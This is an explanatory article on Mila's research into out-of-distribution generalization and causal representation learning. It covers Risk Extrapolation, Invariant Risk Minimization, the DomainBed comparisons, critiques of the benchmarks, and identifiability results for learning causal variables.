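# Mila's research on out-of-distribution generalization and causal representation learning

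## Why do models fail when the data change, and what do causes have to do with it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on data from a different distribution than its training data. Many models are worse at this than their test scores suggest, because they are usually tested on held-back data from the same source. One line of research starts from the idea that a model should keep working when circumstances change if it predicts an outcome from its causes rather than from whatever happens to accompany it. Causal representation learning extends this idea to raw data such as pixels, where nobody has listed the variables that might be causes.

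Researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, worked on out-of-distribution generalization and causal representation learning between about 2019 and 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila in 1993, set out the programme in his Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2019). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a training method that evens out a model's performance across its training data sets. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) presented the fuller causal programme, a joint effort led from Tübingen, where Bernhard Schölkopf works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Three of the paper's seven authors, including Bengio, were at Mila, and the others worked at the Max Planck Institute, ETH Zurich and Google.

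### What ordinary training guarantees

Take a model f that receives an input x, say a photograph, and returns a guess at a label y, say the name of the animal in it. The distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. A loss function ℓ scores the guess against the true label; in the simplest case a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. Data may come from several environments, meaning sets of circumstances under which somebody collects them (a hospital, a country, a camera). Each environment e has its own distribution Pₑ, and the model's risk there is its average loss over that distribution:

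Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₑ

Nobody can compute this exactly, since nobody has the distribution, only a sample from it. Ordinary training therefore pools the n examples from all environments and minimizes their average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It rests on solid theory as long as the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As the number of training examples, n, grows, a given model's average loss on them approaches its true risk, and Schölkopf and colleagues cite theorems showing that suitable learning algorithms converge to the lowest achievable risk.

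But the average approaches only the risk under the distribution that supplied the examples. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of pasture photographs wrong and 60% of beach photographs. If 95 in 100 photographs show pastures and the rest beaches, its error rate is about 5%. If only 20 in 100 show pastures, the rate is about 48%, though the model is the same. The theorems remain true in the second case, but they concern the risk under the original distribution, while the user now cares about the risk under the new one.

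The pasture and beach example comes from a well-known figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows how a commercial image-recognition service labeled photographs of cows. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The usual explanation, which Krueger and colleagues repeat, is that such a model has learned to recognize the grass.

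Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which provides stronger evidence than a few photographs. They used pictures from camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the old locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Background evidently matters, but even with most of it removed, the error rate was 2.5 times as high at the new locations as at the old ones, compared with about 2.2 times before cropping.

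Larger models have not solved the problem. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes generalization to new camera locations as a persistent problem. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, which can classify over 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Even a single camera records more than one environment, because the seasons change both the vegetation and the animals that pass. When the team simply retrained the model on a camera's past pictures, it often did worse on the next period's pictures than it did without retraining.

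Misleading cues, such as the beach behind a cow, cause real failures but only a minority of errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about images that contain such a cue, for example an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 answered 29% of them correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions and the 41% expected from random guessing. These questions are hard by construction, however, because the team drew them from another model's errors. It started with 11,225 errors by GPT-4o and, after screening by GPT-4o and then by people, attributed 194 of them to misleading cues. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on test sets where it misclassified a third to a half of the images, and attributes about 6% of those errors to reliance on background.

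### Two ways for data to change

A joint distribution can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) describes how the label depends on the input. Covariate shift changes only P(X). For example, a camera moved to a shadier spot takes more dark pictures, but a dark picture of a coyote should still be labeled "coyote."

The second factor, P(Y|X), can also change, and does so easily when the label causes the input. Flu causes coughing, for example. During an epidemic, people with flu are as likely to cough as before, but a larger share of coughing patients have flu, so a model that learned P(flu | cough) in a quiet month will underestimate it. Krueger and colleagues observe that many methods for OOD generalization assume a fixed P(Y|X), and that this assumption is easy to violate.

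Under this scheme, how we classify the shift in the cow example depends on whether we consider the whole photograph or only its background. The right label for the whole photograph has not changed, which makes this a covariate shift, but the right label given only the background has. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but the link breaks in other environments.

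Arjovsky (2021) uses the cow example as a thought experiment in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a New York University thesis with Bengio on its committee. Suppose 80% of cow pictures in one country show green pasture, and 90% in another. Shape always identifies a cow, while grass does so only most of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would rely on shape. ERM fails because real data are limited and large models have more parameters than examples. If every spurious feature were like this, more and better photographs would solve the problem and causality would add little. The harder cases, where the spurious feature predicts *better* than the real one, require a notation for causes to describe them.

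### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, together with one equation per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph), and Uᵢ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. The sign := assigns a value, as in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. Each equation is the mechanism of its variable. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged.

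A causal graph contains information that a distribution lacks. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. If we observe only these two quantities and make no further assumptions, all three graphs can generate the same data. But releasing more storks would change the birth rate only under the first graph. The causal approach to OOD generalization treats a change of environment as this kind of intervention, whether deliberate or not.

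Their example of altitude and temperature shows what the approach buys. Altitude A has a causal effect on the average annual temperature T at a weather station. One can write the joint distribution in either of two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T|A) = P(T) P(A|T)

The two are algebraically equivalent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stations are either in valleys or on mountains, and that 10% of valley stations and 80% of mountain stations count as cold. Those percentages are P(T|A), and they come from physics, so they should be nearly the same in Austria and Switzerland. But people have placed the stations differently in the two countries, with, say, 20% on mountains in Austria and 50% in Switzerland.

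| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations on mountains, P(A) | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that a mountain station is cold, from P(T\|A) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all stations that are cold, P(T) | 24% | 45% |
| Chance that a cold station is on a mountain, from P(A\|T) | 67% | 89% |

A model trained in one country to predict temperature from altitude still works in the other, but a model that predicts altitude from temperature does not, although it may have been just as accurate in the first country. The countries differ in their distribution of altitudes, P(A), but altitude affects temperature in the same way in both, so P(T|A) stays the same. The difference in P(A) changes both P(T) and P(A|T), which is why the second model fails. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms.

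### Invariance as a test

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes finding a variable's direct causes by looking for relations that stay fixed across environments. It starts from a proposition about linear structural causal models. If Y is the variable to predict, its distribution given its direct causes stays the same when interventions alter any of the other variables, provided nobody intervenes on Y itself. This is because those interventions leave the equation that produces Y unchanged. The property need not hold for indirect causes or for an incomplete set of direct ones.

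For every subset of the candidate variables, the procedure tests whether the relation of Y to that subset is the same in all environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With a test at the 5% level, the probability of reporting no false cause is at least 95%. The procedure is cautious, and with data from a single environment it reports nothing, because every relation is trivially constant and even the empty set passes. Adding environments can make more causes identifiable, and never fewer. The main results also assume that no hidden variable influences Y. The number of subsets grows too quickly with the number of variables for the procedure to handle data such as images, which have thousands of pixels.

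Arjovsky has a three-line model that shows why one would want invariance even with unlimited data:

X₁ := noise
Y := X₁ + noise
X₂ := βY + noise

Each noise term is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. β is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and it could take any value in later environments. When β is large, X₂ is nearly a scaled-up copy of Y, so it predicts Y very well. Minimizing the average squared error over the two training environments gives the rule 0.18 X₁ + 0.054 X₂. The table compares the expected squared error of this rule with that of a rule that uses X₁ itself as its prediction.

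| Prediction for Y | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.18 X₁ + 0.054 X₂ | 0.29 | 0.08 | 277 |
| Cause only: X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ERM has clearly lower training error, and it would also do better on any test data held out from the same two environments. But the training data show that the relation with X₂ is unstable. Fitting each environment separately gives a best weight on X₂ of about 0.10 in the first and 0.05 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone gives the same result in both. A learner that avoids unstable relations would drop X₂, even though this raises its training error.

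The procedure of Peters and colleagues would not identify X₁ as a cause here, because Y has the same distribution in both environments and the empty set of predictors therefore also passes the invariance test. It could identify X₁ only if some environment disturbed X₁. Predicting robustly and identifying causes are related but different tasks. Krueger and colleagues, who aim for robust prediction, note that an invariant relation need not be causal to be useful for prediction.

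### No generalization without assumptions

The rule "predict X₁" is safe only because β can vary between environments and the equation for Y cannot. In a new environment where Y := −X₁ + noise, the rule's expected squared error would rise from 1 to 5, and no one could have predicted this from the two training environments.

Researchers commonly measure OOD performance by a model's worst risk over a family of possible environments, max Rₑ(f). If the family contains every conceivable distribution, then for any classifier there is one in which its predictions are always wrong, so no method beats any other. Researchers therefore have to restrict the family, and the restriction is an assumption about the world that the training data can't fully verify. ERM also relies on an assumption. Arjovsky shows that, with enough data, no method does better than ERM if future environments come from the same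 source as the training environments, the goal is good average performance, and nothing else is known.

The causal approach assumes that anything may change except the mechanism that produces Y. This is plausible for the physics of mountain air but less plausible for a diagnosis, where doctors may revise the criteria and so directly change the mechanism that produces the label. Krueger and colleagues instead assume that future shifts will be of the same kinds as the differences among the training environments, though possibly much larger.

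## How does Risk Extrapolation work, and how well does it do?

Risk Extrapolation (REx) trains a model to handle distribution shifts larger than any in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* presents it as an extension of group distributionally robust optimization and an alternative to Invariant Risk Minimization, two earlier methods. All three are easiest to compare on a small test problem called Colored MNIST.

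### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the problem from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are wrong on purpose. Each digit is red or green depending on its label, with exceptions whose frequency varies by environment. A model can therefore guess the label from the shape of the digit or from its color, with these error rates:

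| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use color | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Use shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Color is the spurious feature, but in training it predicts the label better than shape does, with an average error of 15% versus 25%. Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes average error, so it favors color and fails at test time.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains for the worst mixture of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment e a weight λₑ of at least zero, and the weights add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture is simply the worst single environment:

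max Σₑ λₑRₑ(f) = maxₑ Rₑ(f)

This robust objective guards against a change in the proportions of known environments, such as more beach photographs and fewer pastures. On Colored MNIST it still favors color, because predicting from color has a worst training error of 20%, compared with 25% for shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under standard technical conditions, the solution of such an objective is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and reweighting the environments doesn't help if the spurious feature is useful in all of them.

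Their alternative, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), splits the model into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every training environment. A classifier that uses color should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single color-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in both, so it meets the requirement.

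Checking this requirement exactly means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing w would lower the risk:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + γ Σₑ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²

The second term is zero when no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in any environment, and γ sets the term's weight. The objective is only an approximation, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variants of Colored MNIST on which it fails, most clearly when color is the stable feature and shape is the unstable one.

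### The two REx objectives

Krueger and colleagues started from group DRO and relaxed one condition. In minimax REx (MM-REx) the weights still add up to 1, but they may be negative, down to a limit λ_min. With m environments the worst case is then

(1 − mλ_min) maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_min Σₑ Rₑ(f)

Setting λ_min to zero gives group DRO. When λ_min is negative, the hardest environment gets a weight above 1 and every other environment gets a negative weight. In effect, this extends the line from the easier environments to the hardest one and trains for a point beyond it.

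Colored MNIST shows why extrapolation is useful. Color has an error rate of 20% in one training environment and 10% in the other, so no ordinary mixture of the two can reach the 90% of the test environment. Weighting the first by 8 and the second by −7 does reach it (8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%), and reproduces the test environment exactly. The error rate of shape stays at 25% under the same weights. Some weights don't correspond to any real environment. Weights of 10 and −9, for example, would give color an error rate of 110%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolated "distributions" can contain negative probabilities.

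The second version, variance REx (V-REx), drops the worst case and penalizes differences between the risks directly:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

V-REx is the same as ordinary training when β is zero and the environments are the same size. As β grows, training puts more weight on making the risks equal, relative to making them low. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and used it for most of their experiments.

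For color, the two training risks are 0.20 and 0.10. Their sum is 0.30 and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0025, so the V-REx objective is 0.30 + 0.0025β. For shape, the objective is 0.50 for any β, so shape has the lower objective when β exceeds 80. The MM-REx objective is 0.20 − 0.1λ_min for color and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective when λ_min is below −0.5.

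| Objective (lower is better) | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, average risk | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| MM-REx with λ_min = −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| V-REx with β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

These thresholds hold only if the model must choose one of the two rules and risk is the share of wrong answers. In the paper, the model is a neural network that can blend the two cues, and it trains on a smooth loss that also depends on its confidence. In practice, it therefore moves gradually from color to shape as β rises.

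REx also handles covariate shift differently from IRM. When that is the only kind of shift, the full input already meets IRM's requirement, so IRM offers no advantage over ERM. But a model with limited capacity or data may do worse on inputs that are rare in one environment and common in another, which can create differences in risk between environments that REx penalizes.

### What the theorems require

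Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to find the causes of Y. Their Theorem 1 assumes a linear structural causal model with normally distributed noise. It also assumes that the environments include three interventions on each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value. Under these assumptions, a linear predictor with the same mean squared error in every environment gives each direct cause of Y its weight from the equation that produces Y, and gives every other input variable a weight of zero.

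To prove this, suppose some weights are wrong, and take the wrongly weighted variable that comes last in the causal order, so that fixing its value doesn't affect the other wrongly weighted variables. If we fix it at x, the mean squared error is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so interventions that fix the variable at three different values can't all produce the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks.

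Risk Extrapolation requires only the average prediction error to match across environments, whereas Peters and colleagues required the whole distribution of errors to match. It makes two assumptions similar to theirs, that the inputs include all direct causes of Y and that nobody intervenes on Y itself. It also assumes that the lowest achievable error is the same for every input, which the paper calls homoskedasticity.

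The theorem requires three interventions per variable, or 30 for ten variables. A Colored MNIST image has 392 input values (14 by 14 pixels in two color channels), so it would require 1,176 interventions, but the training data have only two environments. The theorem also assumes linear relations, and the relation between pixels and digits is not linear. The theorem therefore doesn't explain REx's success on Colored MNIST.

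Theorem 2 does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks under all of the infinitely many possible interventions on the inputs. Krueger and colleagues offer it only for insight. They note that even with all these environments, ERM may not find the causes, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. If we add data from the reversed environment to the Colored MNIST training set, the color rule's average error stays below 25% until that environment supplies about 13% of the data. Below that share, ERM still favors color, even though the data contain plenty of evidence against it.

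In the doctoral thesis *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Krueger (2021) calls this remark the best summary of the paper's theory and takes it to explain why good performance on a large, diverse data set should not be expected to solve OOD generalization. The example supports the narrower conclusion that diversity is not enough if the informative cases are rare, since ERM picks shape without any special method when they exceed 13%.

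The equal-noise assumption also matters in practice. Take again the chain from X₁ to Y to X₂, this time with each effect equal to its cause plus noise. If we predict Y as aX₁ + bX₂, the expected squared error is

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²

where the three σ² terms are the noise variances of X₁, Y and X₂. If the environments differ only in σ₂², the risks are equal only when b = 0. The best choice of a is then 1, which is the causal rule. But if they differ only in σ_Y², the risks are equal only when b = 1. The best choice of a is then 0, and the model predicts Y entirely from its effect.

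REx fails when the problem is harder in some environments than in others, because it cannot distinguish this from a model that fits poorly. This would happen with data from hospitals whose diagnoses differ in reliability. In one of the paper's simulations of this situation, REx's weights on the non-causal variables had a mean squared error of 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline for the noise in each environment, but this did not work.

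### Results in the paper

On Colored MNIST itself, both REx objectives and IRM learned to ignore color.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The best possible score without color is 75%. V-REx's lead over IRM is too small to be strong evidence that it performs better, given the error margins of 0.9 and 2.5 points. Krueger and colleagues also warn that the table includes results obtained by tuning on the test set, which isn't possible in a real application because nobody has test data from the new environment.

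The penalty also needs careful timing and has to become strong after roughly 100 passes through the training data. If it becomes strong too early, before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network toward giving the same answer for every input. If it becomes strong too late, the network has already memorized the training examples, so its training risks are all close to zero and nearly equal, and the penalty has almost no effect. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM alone, given enough time, drives both the REx and IRM penalties toward zero. This is a serious problem for large networks, which can usually fit their training data almost perfectly.

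REx had a clearer advantage over IRM when the team added covariate shift by varying the balance of classes, particular digits or shades of color between the training environments. V-REx did significantly better in all three variants. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, the team tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. With strong imbalance, IRM never beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants, so most settings failed for REx as well.

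The team also tested REx on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of movement tasks. They gave the learner a noisy reading of the robot's state, plus a noise-free copy of one or two of its values. They multiplied the copy by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test time. A learner is likely to rely on the copy because it has no noise, but its relationship to the robot's state changes with the multiplier. With settings chosen on a third task, REx outperformed IRM and ERM on two tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. This is better evidence than the Colored MNIST table because the tuning didn't involve the tasks used for testing, though the researchers had again added the spurious feature themselves.

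REx's advantage mostly disappeared on data without an artificial cue. When using 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise, REx averaged 55.5% accuracy, IRM 55.3% and ERM 54.6%, with error margins of about 5 points.

### The tie on DomainBed

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine methods, including IRM, on seven image data sets under identical conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, hides one environment at a time, trains on the rest and averages the results. After training 45,900 networks, they found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever rule they used to choose settings. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the lesson was that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

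Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four data sets that needed the least computation and took the other figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The task in PACS is to recognize objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in several styles.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
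| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

The 52.1% for V-REx on Colored MNIST averages over three environments, each hidden in turn, so it is not comparable with the earlier 68.7%, which covers only the reversed environment. It is still a poor result. When the reversed environment is in the training data, color is not useful on average, and even ERM should learn to use shape and score up to 75%. When the reversed environment is hidden, a model that uses color scores 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3, which is close to the scores of ERM, IRM and V-REx, so IRM and V-REx probably failed on the reversed environment just as ERM did.

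The likely reason is the rule used to choose settings for these figures. It keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments, where color predicts the label better than shape does, so it tends to discard the shape-based models that REx and IRM are meant to produce. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with data from the hidden environment instead, IRM reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%. They don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, and argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a way of choosing its settings. Across all seven data sets, IRM was only 0.3 points ahead of ERM even with settings chosen this way.

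Newer methods have done somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports scores on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method.

In the 2021 thesis, Krueger wrote that invariant prediction had so far had "limited success" in solving the robustness problems of deep networks. He knew of one notable exception, work by Wald and colleagues, who trained models to be calibrated in every environment, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time in each. He thought other built-in preferences of learning systems might matter at least as much as invariance.

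### Two extensions

Ethan Caballero and Dinghuai Zhang, two of Krueger's co-authors at Mila, helped diagnose these failures theoretically in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies tasks in which the stable features contain all the information there is about the label. Recognizing a cow by its shape is roughly such a task, but Colored MNIST is not, because a quarter of its labels are random errors. In these tasks, a classifier that uses shape but also gives some weight to grass can be right every time in every training environment. Its risks are then all zero, so requiring equal risks does not rule it out, yet it may fail on a beach.

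"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that OOD generalization in linear classification is impossible without much stronger restrictions on how the data may shift than linear regression needs. Even with those restrictions, invariance alone is insufficient. The paper therefore adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the model's representation may carry. For example, if an animal's shape is enough to identify it, the grass in the background is redundant, so the constraint favors leaving it out. The paper proves that combining invariance with the bottleneck fixes key failures in tasks like this and keeps the earlier successes of invariance in others.

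The second extension applied REx to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a model misclassify it. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Ibrahim and colleagues treated different attacks as different environments. On MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, REx consistently improved on the baseline defenses, both against combinations of attacks used in training and against combinations that included new ones. It often lowered accuracy on unaltered images but raised worst-case accuracy by much more. Adversarial attacks suit REx because researchers can generate as many environments as they like and the correct label never changes.

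### Can the benchmarks detect the problem?

The tie on DomainBed may be due as much to the data sets as to the methods. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed data sets do not deliberately link a misleading cue to the label. A sketch of a dog is harder to recognize than a photograph, but not necessarily because the photographs contained a cue that reverses in sketches.

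Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this concern in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a benchmark penalized reliance on a spurious feature, models that relied on it would do better on familiar data and worse on new data. This happens on Colored MNIST, where predicting from color is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate at test time, while predicting from shape is 75% accurate in both. The team derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed the pattern, so a tie on those data sets is weak evidence about REx or IRM.

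Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a real model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It could therefore miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

A benchmark's average accuracy can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the new-environment examples for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays, one such subset contained 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on this subset.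 The largest such subset covered about 25% of the test images in a camera-trap data set, 30% in VLCS and 6% in PACS.

The search looks for negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. Salaudeen's team guarded against this by testing each subset on models that weren't used to select it. Noise could also explain the negative correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce them. But when Salaudeen's team selected the most frequently misclassified images, the correlation was weak rather than strongly negative, which counts against this explanation.

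However, the methods might not do well even on better benchmarks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data. Methods designed for OOD generalization significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

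## Can a model learn causal variables from raw data, and does it need to?

The procedure of Peters and colleagues starts from a list of candidate causes. REx can do without the list, because it only compares risks, but it doesn't tell anyone what the causes are. Schölkopf and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, which is for the model to find the causal variables itself. They write an observation as

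X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

The learner receives X, such as the pixels of an image. S₁ to Sₙ are the causal variables behind X, such as the positions of the objects in the scene, and are far fewer than the pixels. A structural causal model relates these variables to each other, and a process G turns them into pixels. The learner knows neither the variables nor G.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

Schölkopf and colleagues rely on the independent causal mechanisms principle to recognize the right variables. The principle holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. In the altitude example, building more stations on mountains does not change how air cools with height, and no one could learn how air cools with height from a map of the stations.

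Variables can be statistically dependent even when the mechanisms that relate them are independent. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, but a useful representation should treat them as separate things. Much of the earlier work on "disentangled" representations looked for statistically independent factors, which would be the wrong goal for learning causal variables.

They conjecture from this principle that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms, and they call this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In their example, a finger moves and a nearby object falls. The intervention directly changed only the finger's position, and the object fell because of a mechanism that stayed the same. In the image, however, many pixels change, and all of them may change if the camera or the lighting moves. A description in which changes look sparse is therefore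 more likely to use the right variables. This hypothesis about the world can fail. For example, moving a model to a new hospital may change the patients, the equipment and the diagnostic habits all at once.

Data from a single distribution cannot identify the causal variables on its own. If an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them perfectly, any invertible transformation of those numbers works just as well, provided the decoder reverses it first. Requiring the numbers to be independent may not help. If two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables with the same joint distribution, so more images of the same kind would not reveal the angle. The missing information has to come from assumptions about G or from data in which something has changed.

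### Speed of adaptation as a clue

Two years before the joint paper, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues at Mila tried to use such changes as a training signal in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019). They began with the easiest case, in which the learner observes two variables, A and B, and only has to work out which causes which. Each variable takes ten values, and A causes B. One model factors the joint distribution as P(A) P(B|A) and the other as P(B) P(A|B), and both fit data from a single distribution equally well. The experiment then changes P(A).

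| Model | Numbers in the first factor | Numbers in the second factor | Numbers to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B (correct) | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| B causes A | 9 | 90 | 99 |

A distribution over ten values has nine free numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1, and a conditional distribution has nine for each of ten conditions, or 90 in total. The correct model has to relearn only the nine numbers in P(A). The other model has to relearn all 99, because both of its factors change, just as both P(T) and P(A|T) differed between Austria and Switzerland. With fewer numbers to relearn, the correct model should need fewer examples.

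The team compared the two models over 10,000 runs, using 100 training distributions with 100 changes to each. The correct model adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because either model can fit the new distribution with enough data. The useful evidence therefore comes from many short episodes. In a second experiment, the learner began with a 50% belief in each direction and, after every episode, shifted toward the model that had predicted the new examples better while adapting. Its belief in the correct direction approached 100% within 500 episodes, without being told what had changed.

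The size of the advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If P(B|A) changes completely and P(A) does not, the correct model must relearn 90 numbers and the incorrect model up to 99, so there is little difference in speed to detect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is smaller in this case.

The team also tried a version in which A and B were hidden. The learner received two numbers that mixed A and B through a rotation, and had to learn both the causal direction and the angle that undid the rotation. It found a valid angle. But this encoder has one adjustable number, whereas a network that reads images may have millions, and the team called the work only a first step.

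### A proof that interventions can reveal the variables

Later research asked when the hidden variables can be recovered at all. An identifiability theorem answers this by proving that the data and some assumptions determine the variables, up to stated ambiguities such as order and scale. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, a collaboration that included Mahajan and Bengio at Mila, proved one for data from interventions. Writing z for the hidden variables and x for the observation, they assume the following:

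- The observation is x = g(z), without noise, where g is a polynomial of finite degree. Its coefficient matrix has full column rank, which guarantees that different values of z give different observations.
- The values that z takes fill some solid region of space, so that no hidden variable is an exact function of the others.
- A second data set comes from an intervention that fixes one variable, zᵢ, at a constant. The remaining variables still fill a solid region of their own space.

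The learner trains an encoder and a decoder that together reproduce every observation exactly. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as g, and the encoder's outputs must also fill a solid region. Finally, one output, ẑₖ, must stay constant on the interventional data. The theorem then says that

ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + b

for some constants e and b. The learner has recovered the hidden variable up to its unit and its zero point. It needs to know which observations came from the intervention, but not which variable was fixed or at what value.

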